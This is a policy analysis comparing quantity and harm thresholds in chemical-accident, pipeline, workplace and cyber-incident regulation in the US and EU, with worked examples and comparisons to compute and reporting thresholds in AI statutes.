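q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + … ≥ 1

The directive applies if the sum of the ratios of each substance's amount on the site to its limit is 1 or more.

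A site might hold 6 tonnes of chlorine, which has a limit of 10 tonnes, and 25 tonnes of another toxic substance, which has a limit of 50. Neither reaches its limit, but the directive covers the site because 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, which is more than 1. The operator would have to cut the chlorine to less than 5 tonnes, or the other substance to less than 20, for the site to fall outside the directive.

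The directive has a second, higher set of limits that brings heavier duties, including a detailed safety report. For these two substances the higher limits are 25 and 200 tonnes, so the sum is 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.365. The site therefore has only the lighter duties.

Dividing each substance's tonnage by its limit expresses it as a fraction of a dangerous amount, so that different substances can be added together. This makes sense only if the limits are consistent with each other, so that 10 tonnes of chlorine is about as dangerous as 50 tonnes of the other substance. It also assumes that harms add linearly. Two chemicals that react violently when they meet are more dangerous than the sum indicates. Two tanks at opposite ends of a large site are probably less dangerous, but both count because the European rule adds up quantities across the whole establishment, not within a single process.

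The directive softens this rule in two ways. Operators add up health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards separately. They can also leave out a substance if they hold no more than 2 percent of its limit and keep it where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. The same arithmetic could in principle combine deaths with dollars, which the AI statutes count separately.

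### What the lists missed in West, Texas

In April 2013, a fire at a fertilizer distributor in the town of West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 260. Ammonium nitrate was not on the EPA's list or OSHA's. The company had filed a risk management plan with the EPA, but the plan covered the anhydrous ammonia that the company also sold, which is a toxic gas when it leaks.

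The EPA had built most of its list around chemicals that drift through the air or form a flammable cloud. Ammonium nitrate is a solid that is fairly stable unless heated or contaminated, so it was unlikely to meet the criteria that put chlorine and phosgene on the list.

Adding ammonium nitrate to a list would not necessarily have been enough. Seveso III lists it, but the lowest limit for ordinary fertilizer grades is 1,250 tonnes. The site in West held about 50 tonnes, so a European depot with the same stock would have been far below the limit. The danger in West came from a fire in a wooden building close to homes, schools and a nursing home, and a limit in tonnes takes none of these factors into account.

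The company still had a general duty under the 1990 amendments, which require anyone handling an extremely hazardous substance to identify the dangers and run a safe plant. The EPA notes that this duty applies whatever the quantity, and had pointed to it when dropping sulfuric acid from the list. The duty is a standard, in the sense used earlier, and its weakness, like that of other standards, is that it isn't specific. It does not require a small distributor to write a plan for a particular chemical, so officials have no plan to read. Enforcement tends to come after an accident.

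President Obama responded to the explosion with an executive order on chemical safety, which led the EPA to tighten its programme in 2017. The agency did not add ammonium nitrate to its list, and the chemical was still not on it in June 2026.

### Staying below the threshold

In 1992 OSHA openly suggested that small firms could save money by staying below the threshold. The White House budget office had worried that the workplace rule would cost small firms a lot and benefit them little. OSHA replied that a small business could order smaller shipments more often, or spread its stock around the site so that one leak would not release everything. It also lowered its estimate of what small firms would pay, partly because it assumed some would cut their stocks this way.

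That was a forecast. The firms that did it are hard to count because a plant that stays below the EPA's threshold does not have to file a plan.

Smaller stocks make a plant safer in one respect. If a company takes 2,000 pounds of chlorine every week instead of 8,000 every month, its worst possible leak shrinks by three quarters. But workers now connect and disconnect containers four times as often, and more trucks carry chlorine through town. The EPA's programme does not cover chemicals in transport, so part of the danger has moved outside its scope.

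### The American programme since 2024

The Risk Management Program covers roughly 12,000 sites, according to *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* (Minovi, 2026). Minovi works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The EPA strengthened the programme under Obama, cut it back in 2019 under Trump, and strengthened it again in 2024 under Biden.

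The 2024 amendments require certain plants to look for safer technologies and to bring in outside auditors after an accident. Companies must also analyse the root causes of some accidents, give workers a larger say and share more information with the public. They must meet most of these requirements by May 10, 2027, and update their plans to match by May 10, 2028.

The amendments may not last that long. Several states and industry groups challenged them in *Oklahoma v. EPA*, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. On February 24, 2026, the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed to undo much of the 2024 rule. Its main targets are the technology reviews, outside audits, public information and worker participation, along with some emergency measures (Mills and Brogdon, *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*, 2026).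 Existing plants would no longer have to do the technology reviews, according to *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), from Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP). The EPA expects the proposal to save companies $235 million to $242 million a year. The regulations still contained the 2024 requirements in June 2026.

These disputes have been about what a plant must do once it is above the threshold, and the thresholds themselves have hardly changed. The list had 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances in 1994 and has the same numbers today, even though Congress told the EPA to review it at least every five years. A figure is probably easier to keep for 30 years when it only decides who a programme covers and politicians can argue about the duties separately.

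### Computing power as a quantity

The AI statutes use a similar threshold quantity, classing a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. A company can count these operations before anyone is hurt, just as it can count pounds of chlorine. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and a more capable model can generally give more help to someone who wants to build a weapon.

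The link between quantity and harm is looser for AI than for chemicals, partly because it changes over time. A pound of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 1994, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train could be matched two years later with an eighth as many, or about 1.25 × 10^25, which is well below the threshold. The estimate concerns how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous they are. Still, an AI threshold needs the regular review that the EPA's list has managed without.

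The AI threshold is also a single number for every kind of model, whereas the EPA sets separate weights for chemicals such as chlorine and chloroform. A small model trained on the genetic sequences of viruses might be more useful to a bioterrorist than a much larger one trained mostly on web pages. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

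Computing power needs an aggregation rule too. California's law adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning or other substantial changes the developer makes. The chemical rule instead counts what is present at one moment, because chlorine that a plant used last month cannot leak, whereas last month's training still affects the model. But the California count leaves out the computing that a model uses to answer questions, even though models often do better on hard problems when they have more of it. It also counts each model separately, so a developer could run five models together, each trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and none would be a frontier model. A Seveso-style sum would put them over the threshold, at 1.5 times the limit, but it would be hard to justify because the abilities of five weaker models don't add up to those of one stronger model in the way that five tanks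 of chlorine add up to a bigger leak.

The chemical programme supplements its crude quantity thresholds with a closer assessment of risk. A plant above the threshold can qualify for lighter duties by showing that its worst leak would not reach the public. The AI laws also require tests for dangerous abilities, but a developer whose tests find nothing alarming has the same duties to publish and report as before. Below their thresholds, the AI laws have nothing like the general duty that applies to chemicals in any amount.

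The state AI laws also treat small companies differently from the chemical rules. When OSHA asked whether it should exempt small plants, most commenters said no, because the potential for a catastrophe depends on the amount of a chemical present, not the size of the plant, and OSHA agreed. The state AI laws do not require a start-up with little revenue to publish a plan for its catastrophic risks, even if its model is as capable as a large developer's.

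## Chemical and pipeline accident reports triggered by harm

The quantity rules put duties on a plant before anything leaks. Other rules require a report after an accident if the harm reaches a certain level, and a single death or hospital admission is usually enough. That threshold is far lower than those in the AI statutes.

### One death, one admission or $1 million

The Chemical Safety Board is a US agency that investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes but cannot fine anyone. Its reporting rule covers accidental releases into the air from fixed sites. The owner or operator must report a release within eight hours if it results in a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines substantial property damage as an estimated $1 million or more in damage on or off the site.

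A serious injury is one that leads to formal admission to hospital as an inpatient. A worker who breathes chlorine and goes home after six hours in an emergency room does not have a serious injury under this definition. A similar definition in the AI statutes would settle most cases like the earlier one, in which 200 people were kept in hospital for a night. The measure is imperfect because a cautious hospital may admit people whom a crowded one would send home.

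The rule applies to any amount of a substance, whether or not it is on a government list. The Chemical Safety Board's *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020), which contains the final rule and the reasons for it, treats a substance as extremely hazardous if it may cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. Once a release has killed somebody, there is little doubt that the substance qualifies. The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, supported this approach and gave ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded in West, Texas, as an example of a hazardous substance that lists leave out.

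Property damage means damage to tangible property, including loss of its use. One commenter wanted to count only damage "directly resulting from the incident". The Board refused because companies would have trouble deciding which damage was direct, and indirect damage can cost just as much. A company's estimate should include any business interruption the damage causes.

### Thirty years late

Congress told the Board to write this rule in 1990. The Board opened in 1998 and learned of accidents from news searches and calls to the National Response Center, the government hotline for chemical releases. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general urged the Board to write the rule, and Congress's auditors did the same in 2008. In 2009 the Board asked the public for ideas and received 27 comments, but it did not publish a proposal for ten years.

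Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, which represents government environmental workers, sued the Board along with other campaigners. In February 2019 Judge Amit Mehta gave the Board 12 months to produce a rule, calling its inaction "an egregious abdication of a statutory obligation" (quoted in the law firm Akin Gump's *Expect New Chemical Safety Board Reporting Regs By Fall*). The Board appealed but withdrew the appeal that August (Business Insurance, *Chemical safety board withdraws appeal over accident reporting*, 2019). The rule took effect on March 23, 2020.

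Many companies still thought a separate requirement to report to the Chemical Safety Board was unnecessary, since they already had to call the hotline about large releases. The Board checked its own records, which covered 1,923 incidents over about ten years that had killed someone or put someone in hospital. It found a matching hotline report for only 253 of them, or 13 percent. Even for those 253, the Board heard about the incident from the news media first 61 percent of the time. Part of the reason for the missing reports is that some laws require a call only when the release exceeds a set quantity, and a smaller release can still kill a worker in an enclosed room.

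### How the Board chose its figure

The 1990 law uses the phrase "substantial property damages" without giving a number. The Board began with the ordinary meaning of "substantial" and with a congressional report, which described damage that is "very costly to repair or correct" and excluded incidental damage to equipment. These ruled out a figure as low as $100, and the Board thought $10 million was too high because any reasonable person would call much smaller amounts substantial.

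The Board then looked at figures that other bodies used. The federal disaster agency, FEMA, counts a building as substantially damaged if repairs would cost at least half its market value, but the Board found this test too narrow and too complicated for the variety of businesses it deals with. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, had suggested $50,000, a limit that the Department of Transportation used. A petroleum industry standard records fires and explosions that do at least $100,000 of damage and assigns them severity points: 1 at $100,000, 3 at $1 million, 9 at $10 million and 27 at $100 million. The points triple with each tenfold increase in damage, which is one way to avoid a large jump in severity at a single threshold. The Board also had an EPA estimate that accidents at plants in the agency's accident prevention programme did an average of $1,354,578 of damage on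 site. A few very expensive accidents can raise such an average, as the Board seems to have recognised when it noted that the figure was not a median.

None of these settled the matter. The Board's main practical argument was that it had limited capacity. Nearly all of its published investigations involved a death or serious injury, so a low dollar figure would bring in many reports that it was unlikely to follow up. Commenters proposed figures from $50,000 to $5 million, and the Board relied on judgment rather than calculation in keeping $1 million as a "middle-ground marker".

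The Board declined to index the $1 million figure, saying this would complicate a number meant to be simple, and promised to revisit the amount from time to time. The Code of Federal Regulations still had the same figure in December 2025.

The Board did change two other parts of the rule after companies complained. The draft had defined serious injury more broadly, based on the definition employers use for their injury records, and commenters warned that it would produce thousands of reports a year instead of the 200 the Board expected. The Board thought this was exaggerated but narrowed the definition to inpatient admissions anyway. It also doubled the reporting deadline from four hours to eight. It rejected some commenters' requests for 24 hours or more because its investigators try to reach a site within a day. After 24 to 48 hours, some plants' control systems overwrite the data that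 best shows what went wrong.

A company reports what it knows at the time and has 30 days to correct the report without penalty. The Board estimated that a report takes 15 minutes and that the person filing it earns about $37 an hour, or about $9 a report. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated $144 for its own form.

### What companies have reported

The Chemical Safety Board had received reports of 162 incidents by July 2022 (*CSB Releases Chemical Incident Data from Reporting Rule*, 2022) and 609 by the end of February 2026 (slides for the Board's *March Public Meeting*, 2026). The later total averages about 100 a year, half of what the Board had forecast.

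Of the 609 events, 92 involved deaths, 334 involved serious injuries and 292 involved substantial property damage, with some events in two or three of these groups. At most 426 events (92 plus 334) involved a death or serious injury, so at least 183, or 30 percent, were reportable for the damage alone. One supporter of the $1 million figure had expected such cases to be rare.

*Reported Chemical Accidents Rise 60% Since 2021* (2026), in the trade magazine Painting & Coating Industry, reports 83 events in the Board's database for 2021 and 133 for 2025. Events with a death or serious injury rose from 60 to 91, and events with property damage alone rose from 23 to 42. Inflation may account for some of the increase in property damage events, since prices rose by nearly a fifth over those years while the threshold stayed at $1 million. It can't explain the increase in deaths and serious injuries,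 because a hospital admission counts regardless of prices. Either accidents became more common or more companies learned that they had to report them, and the database doesn't show which.

The true number is probably higher. PEER's *Industrial Chemical Accidents Rise Amid Safety Rollbacks* (2026) points out that companies file a single early report and need not update it as more becomes known.

### Europe's longer list

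The Seveso III directive has a longer list of triggers, in its Annex VI. After a major accident at a site that the directive covers, the operator informs the national authorities, and the government must notify the European Commission within a year if the accident meets any one of these criteria:

| Consequence | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Dangerous substance involved in a fire, explosion or leak | 5 percent of the directive's higher limit for that substance |
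| Deaths | 1 |
| People on the site injured and in hospital for at least 24 hours | 6 |
| People outside the site in hospital for at least 24 hours | 1 |
| Homes outside the site damaged and unusable | 1 |
| Evacuation or confinement indoors for more than 2 hours | 500 (persons × hours) |
| Loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone for more than 2 hours | 1,000 (persons × hours) |
| Permanent or long-term damage to legally protected land habitat | 0.5 hectares |
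| Permanent or long-term damage to other land, including farmland | 10 hectares |
| Significant or long-term damage to a river or canal | 10 kilometers |
| Significant or long-term damage to a lake or pond | 1 hectare |
| Significant or long-term damage to a delta, coastline or open sea | 2 hectares |
| Significant damage to groundwater | 1 hectare |
| Property damage on the site | €2 million |
| Property damage outside the site | €500,000 |
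| Effects in another country | Any |

Multiplying persons by hours combines how many people an accident disrupts with how long the disruption lasts. If a leak keeps 120 people indoors for 5 hours, the product is 600, which is above 500, so the government must notify the Commission. If it keeps 200 people indoors for 2 hours and 15 minutes, the product is 450 and the accident doesn't qualify on this ground. A family of four that has to leave home for five and a half days does qualify, at 528. The two-hour minimum also excludes an evacuation of 10,000 people for 90 minutes, even though it comes to 15,000 person-hours.

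The US Board's rule has no such measure. PEER complains that an accident that forces an evacuation need not be reported if no chemical escapes. It cites an emergency at a chemical tank in Garden Grove, California, that drove more than 40,000 people from their homes. Even if they had stayed away for only three hours, that would be 120,000 person-hours, or 240 times the European threshold.

The European list also gives more weight to off-site harm. An accident qualifies if it injures six workers or one neighbour, and the threshold for property damage is four times as high on-site as off-site. Workers and owners have some control over a plant's risks and some share in its profits, while neighbours usually have neither. Some commenters wanted the US Board to separate on-site and off-site damage as well, but the Board called the idea impractical and unwarranted. An explosion that does $1.5 million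 of damage inside a plant is therefore reportable in the United States but would not meet Europe's property test, while one that does €600,000 of damage to nearby shops would meet only Europe's.

The first row of the table can cover accidents even if nobody is hurt. The directive's higher limit for chlorine is 25 tonnes, so a major accident involving at least 5% of that, or 1.25 tonnes, must be reported regardless of injuries. In May 2025, a worker at Olin's chemical plant in Freeport, Texas, took apart equipment on a live chlorine line and released about 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes). One person was seriously injured. If nobody had been hurt, Europe's criteria would still have covered the leak, but coverage under the American rule would have depended on the cost of the damage.

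The annex also asks governments to report accidents and near misses that fall below all of these figures if they are of particular technical interest for preventing major accidents. The US Board declined a commenter's request to require reports of near misses, saying that Congress had let it demand reports only after a death, a serious injury or substantial damage. It conceded that a large release of hydrofluoric acid that by luck hurt nobody might be very significant and still go unreported.

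### A pipeline figure that stood still

Operators of US gas pipelines must report a gas release to the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration if it kills someone, hospitalizes someone as an inpatient, involves an unintentional loss of at least 3 million cubic feet, or causes enough property damage. They must also report any other event they judge significant. They must telephone within an hour of confirming the incident and send a written report within 30 days.

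The property figure was $50,000 from 1984 until 2021, when the agency raised it to $122,000 to make up for inflation. In 1984, an operator would not have had to report a small fire that did $25,000 of damage. By 2019, the same fire would have cost about $61,000 and been included in the federal statistics. Operators therefore had to report smaller and smaller accidents over those 35 years, and the number of recorded incidents could rise even if pipelines were getting safer.

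Gas prices also distorted the data. Until 2011, operators counted the value of escaped gas as part of the damage. A leak of 5 million cubic feet was worth $15,000 at $3 per thousand cubic feet but $65,000 at $13, roughly the peak price in 2008, so the same leak could be reportable in one year and not in another. In 2011 the agency excluded the cost of lost gas and added the volume test.

The figure now changes every July according to a formula:

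New threshold = old threshold × (average consumer price index for the latest full year ÷ average index for the year behind the old threshold)

The $122,000 figure reflected 2019 prices, when the Consumer Price Index averaged 255.7. The index averaged 271.0 in 2021, so the first adjustment, in July 2022, raised the threshold to 122,000 × 271.0 ÷ 255.7, or about $129,300. This method is simpler than the railroads' formula, which tracks railroad wages and equipment prices. Consumer prices are a rougher guide to the cost of repairing a pipeline, but the calculation is harder to get wrong.

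Because each report includes the amount of damage, the agency could adjust for inflation before the 2021 increase by publishing a separate count of "significant" incidents, which used $50,000 in 1984 money and left out the small accidents that inflation had brought in. Analysts can remove extra cases when a threshold is too low, but they can't recover cases that were never collected because it was too high. Since the 2021 increase, a leak that does $80,000 of damage no longer has to be reported on the basis of that damage, even though it might be the first sign of corrosion along a whole line.

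### From three hospital admissions to one

Until the end of 2014, American employers had to report to OSHA only deaths at work and accidents that put three or more workers in hospital as inpatients. If a machine cut off one worker's hand every few months, the employer did not have to report any of those accidents. Since January 1, 2015, employers have also had to report any single inpatient admission, amputation or loss of an eye. They have 24 hours to report these and eight hours to report a death.

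In the first year, employers reported 10,388 severe injuries, about 28 a day, including 7,636 hospital admissions and 2,644 amputations. OSHA could not send an inspector to every one, so it inspected roughly a third and asked most of the other employers to investigate the accident themselves and explain what they would change. It estimated that employers might be failing to report half or more of all severe injuries. Many may not have known about the new duty, since a small firm can go for years without a serious accident.

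The Chemical Safety Board also requires a report for one inpatient admission, yet it receives about one report for every hundred that OSHA does. This is mainly because the Board's rule covers only chemical releases from fixed sites, while OSHA's covers nearly any injury at work. A low threshold produces a manageable number of reports if the events it applies to are rare.

### Learning from small accidents

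The Olin worker who released the chlorine had opened the wrong equipment, which was nearly identical to the pipes the company had shut off and tagged. Three months earlier, contractors at a refinery in Martinez, California, had opened a flange, a bolted joint between pipes, on a line that was still in use, causing a fire that did an estimated $924 million of damage. In October 2024, workers at another refinery, in Deer Park, Texas, had made a similar mistake and released hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, killing two people. The Chemical Safety Board (2026) described the three accidents as part of a "concerning trend", and it has asked the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to write guidelines for marking equipment before anyone opens it.

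None of the three accidents would have met the AI statutes' test for a catastrophe, and neither would the October 2025 explosion at a Tennessee explosives factory that killed 16 workers and put another in hospital. Someone who knew only about chemical accidents that met the test would have had almost nothing to compare, and could not have seen that workers kept opening the wrong pipe.

Filing a report takes a company little effort, but reading and investigating the reports takes staff, and the Board has not kept up. By February 2026 it had published summaries of 94 incidents, about 15 percent of those reported. One of them, an argon leak that suffocated two workers in Utah, had happened three years earlier. *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*, an article in Safety+Health, records 46 new reports in a three-month period in late 2025. The Trump administration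 has proposed eliminating the Board's budget of $14 million a year, according to PEER. If that happened, companies might still have a duty to report, but the Board would have no staff to compare accidents.

The AI statutes set a similarly low threshold for reporting stolen weights and loss of control, but not deliberate misuse. If a model helped someone make a poison that put one person in hospital, its developer would probably not have to report it under the state laws, whereas a factory that accidentally leaked the same poison, with the same result, would have to report it within eight hours.

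## Cyber incident reporting with and without numbers

A cyberattack on a company often causes no injuries or physical damage, so lawmakers have had to look for measures of severity other than the hospital admissions and repair bills that work well enough for chemical accidents. The European Union counts users, hours of disruption and euros lost. The United States mostly relies on words such as "substantial" and "material" and leaves each company to judge whether an attack fits them.

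### Europe's list for digital companies

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires companies in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital services to report "significant" incidents to national authorities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The directive itself defines "significant" in words, as an incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others.

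For eleven kinds of digital company, from cloud providers to social networks, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) replaces those words with a list. An incident is significant if it meets any one of these criteria:

- it has caused, or is capable of causing, a direct loss to the company of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower;
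- it has leaked the company's trade secrets, or could do so;
- it has killed someone or considerably damaged someone's health, or could do so;
- somebody has broken in, apparently with malicious intent, in a way that could severely disrupt operations;
- it passes a threshold for the company's particular type of service.

The loss test's fixed limit of €500,000 equals its limit of 5 percent of turnover when turnover is €10 million. A hosting company with €2 million in turnover has to report a loss above €100,000. If the test used only the fixed limit, a firm with €400,000 in turnover could lose a year's income without having to report it. A cloud provider with €50 billion in turnover could lose €2.5 billion without reporting it if only the percentage applied.

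The words "capable of causing" cover near misses, which the American chemical rule leaves out. Suppose a technician deletes a company's billing records, and a backup restores them within the hour. The incident costs a few hundred euros but would have cost €2 million without the backup. The regulation doesn't specify how likely the larger loss must have been, so whether the company reports the incident would probably depend on how cautious its lawyer is. In a clearer case from the regulation's preamble, an intruder gains lasting access to a network to disrupt it later. That incident is significant even though nothing has stopped working yet.

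The thresholds for each type of service are set in numbers of users and minutes. Where the table gives two user figures, the smaller one applies. All the user figures refer only to users in the EU.

| Service | Complete outage | Partial outage or slowdown | Accidental loss or exposure of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name services, which turn web addresses into numerical ones | Over 30 minutes | Average reply slower than 10 seconds for over an hour | Any, except small configuration errors |
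| Registries of domains such as .eu | Any | Average reply slower than 10 seconds for over an hour | Any |
| Cloud, content delivery and managed IT services | Over 30 minutes | Over 5 percent of users or 1 million, for over an hour | Over 5 percent of users or 1 million |
| Data centres | Any | Over an hour | Not listed |
| Marketplaces, search engines and social networks | Over 5 percent of users or 1 million | Over 5 percent of users or 1 million, for any length of time | Over 5 percent of users or 1 million |
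| Trust services, such as electronic signatures | Over 20 minutes, or over an hour in a calendar week | Over 1 percent of users or 200,000 | Over 0.1 percent of users or 100 |

A partial outage at a cloud service with 400,000 users in the EU meets the reporting threshold when it affects more than 20,000 of them for over an hour. Both business customers and the people who use the service through them count as users, so a contract with a firm whose 3,000 employees all use the service adds 3,001 users.

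Some of these thresholds are strict. The preamble treats a missing feature, such as image search, as limited availability. If image search fails for ten minutes for 6 percent of a search engine's users, the company apparently has to report it. Planned maintenance doesn't count.

The minimum number of affected users for data incidents applies only to accidents. If a cloud company suspects that somebody deliberately tampered with or stole customers' data, the incident is significant even if it affects only one customer.

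### Two thresholds out of six for banks

Financial firms come under a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Under NIS2's list, one criterion is enough. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets DORA's thresholds, usually requires two. An incident is "major" if it affects critical services and passes at least two of these six thresholds:

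- clients and transactions: over 10 percent of the service's clients, over 100,000 clients, over 10 percent of a normal day's transactions, or one of a few similar measures;
- reputation: for example, coverage in the media or repeated complaints from different clients;
- duration: over 24 hours, or over 2 hours of downtime for services that support critical functions;
- geography: an effect in at least two EU countries;
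- data: a loss or corruption of data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements;
- cost: over €100,000.

There is one shortcut. A malicious break-in to critical systems that may lead to data losses is major without passing any other threshold.

Suppose a bank's payment app, which has 900,000 users in one country, goes down for three hours. The outage affects 50,000 clients and 7 percent of the day's transactions, and costs the bank €40,000. It passes only the threshold for duration, so it isn't a major incident. If a newspaper then writes about it, the outage also passes the threshold for reputation, and the bank has to report it to its supervisor.

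Requiring an incident to meet two criteria reduces false alarms, but it can also leave out incidents that are severe in only one way. If a software fault sends €3 million to the wrong accounts in one afternoon and passes none of the other thresholds, the bank doesn't have to report it, even though the loss is 30 times the cost threshold.

### Estimating what nobody has measured

Companies have to apply these tests within hours, often while their systems are still down. Under NIS2, the deadlines start once the company has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that a significant incident has happened. Under DORA, firms must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. They must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

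Both sets of rules allow estimates, but their methods can give different results. A digital company that can't count the users affected must use the highest number that the incident could have affected. A bank estimates from comparable past periods, such as the same weekday in earlier weeks. Suppose an outage destroys the records of who was online at a service with 2 million users. Up to 300,000 of them could have been using the broken feature, and about 60,000 normally use it at that hour. Both thresholds are 100,000 in this case, because the digital company's is 5 percent of users and the bank's, under DORA, is fixed at 100,000 clients. The digital company would use 300,000 and report the outage, while the bank would use 60,000 and stay below the threshold for clients.

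The two lists of financial costs are nearly the same. Both include replacement equipment, overtime, compensation to customers, legal advice and lost revenue, and both exclude insurance premiums and later improvements to security. The AI statutes leave it unclear whether the income a retailer loses while its website is offline counts. Adopting either list would make clear that it does. DORA also counts losses before subtracting any money recovered. If thieves take €150,000 and the bank gets €90,000 back the next day, the loss is still €150,000.

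### When the same fault comes back

A company with a badly built system might have a small failure every few weeks and never reach a threshold. Both EU regulations therefore require companies to treat recurring incidents as one if they have occurred at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test for a reportable incident.

For digital companies, smaller incidents can be added together only under the financial-loss test. Suppose a faulty update tool brings down a cloud company's service in January, March and May, costing €180,000, €150,000 and €220,000. No single loss exceeds €500,000, but together they come to €550,000, so the company reports them as one significant incident. If the outages had cost little but disrupted service for many users, the company could not have added the users together. The wording is also unclear about older incidents.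 If the third outage had come in August, the January outage might still count, or the total might include only the March and August outages, which fall within the same six months.

Firms may combine the effects of repeated incidents when applying any of DORA's thresholds. Suppose a payment firm has a 75-minute outage in February that costs €60,000 and another in April, from the same fault, that costs €55,000. Together they last 150 minutes and cost €115,000, which exceeds the downtime and cost thresholds, so the firm reports one major incident. Client numbers are harder to combine. If each outage affects 6 percent of clients, the total could be 12 percent, or still 6 percent if the same clients were affected both times. The regulation doesn't specify which figure to use.

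Digital companies must check every three months for small incidents that share a cause, and banks must check every month, though DORA exempts the smallest firms. The check requires a company to record incidents too small to report and determine what caused each one, which is more work than noticing a single large failure.

### What financial firms reported in 2025

The EU's three financial regulators, the European Supervisory Authorities, published the first yearly figures in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents, or 0.18 per firm covered by the law, and banks accounted for more than 60 percent. The total excludes about 15 percent of the incidents that firms notified, because their final reports had not arrived by the February 2026 cut-off.

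Most of these incidents were small. Almost 60 percent affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any. Almost 40 percent of the reports recorded no cost, about 10 percent recorded less than €1,000, and 15 percent left the cost field blank. At most about 35 percent could have recorded €1,000 or more, and the threshold was €100,000. The criteria firms relied on most were downtime and the numbers of clients and transactions.

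The regulators suggest that firms were finding problems early and containing them. Another possible explanation is that the thresholds for time and publicity bring in many minor incidents. The cost figures are too poor to show which is right. EU guidance tells firms to count the hours that staff spend on an incident, so many of the reported costs of zero are probably mistakes. Some firms entered dates in the field for money recovered. A firm can measure how long a service was down from its own logs, but the cost of an outage depends on bills that have not arrived and on customers who may or may not leave.

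Only 10 percent of the incidents were cybersecurity incidents, and a third of those were attacks that flood a website with traffic. The other 90 percent came from causes such as system failures and problems at suppliers. In February 2025 a failed storage component in the central banks' payment system stopped settlement for hours, and in April a power cut across Spain and Portugal closed bank branches. Reports rose noticeably in both months because each affected firm files its own. The regulators warn that one failure at a shared supplier can produce dozens of major incidents.

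Figures under NIS2 are harder to interpret. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the incidents that national authorities pass on to it. The number in its "minor impact" category rose from 174 in 2020 to 530 in 2025, while the number of users affected fell from about 69 million to 14 million. The average incident affected about 395,000 users in 2020 and 26,000 in 2025. The increase seems to have come from authorities starting to collect smaller incidents rather than from a tripling of attacks, though the mix of sectors also changed.

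In CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency response team argues that these statistics are unfit for making decisions. One medium-sized country reports even fewer incidents than Austria, and a small country with very low thresholds could outweigh several large ones. In 2025, malicious attacks suddenly overtook system failures as the main cause of incidents, and the published data don't show whether attacks had increased or reporting had changed. Lendl suspects that NIS2 is part of the reason. Austrian companies' voluntary reports contain a much higher share of malicious activity than their mandatory ones.

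This is to be expected where most sectors work from a definition in words and each government fills in the rest. But uniform numerical thresholds don't guarantee uniform reports. In DORA's first year, one company inflated its sector's total by applying the criteria differently for a long period.

### "Substantial" incidents in the United States

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Until then the government had relied on companies to report voluntarily, but attacks such as those on the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline had raised doubts about that approach, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Companies will have to report a "substantial" incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably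 believing that it has happened. The AI laws of New York and Illinois also set a 72-hour deadline, which starts at much the same point.

The duty isn't in force yet. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. The rule was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

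Congress told the agency to consider how many people an incident affects, directly or indirectly, but it set no number, and CISA did not propose one. Under the 2024 proposal, an incident is substantial if it leads to any one of the following:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operations;
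- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- unauthorised access that came through a compromised cloud provider, a similar outside service or the supply chain.

CISA explained that whether a loss is substantial depends on its type, volume, impact and duration. The definition also has to cover 16 sectors, from dams to banks. An hour without computers is a nuisance for an office furniture maker but could be fatal at an emergency call centre, so a single figure for both would make little sense. The agency gave examples instead of figures. An attack that keeps customers from a service for an extended period would typically be substantial. A short outage of a public website that provides no critical service would not, and neither would the theft of one employee's password if other safeguards stopped the thief.

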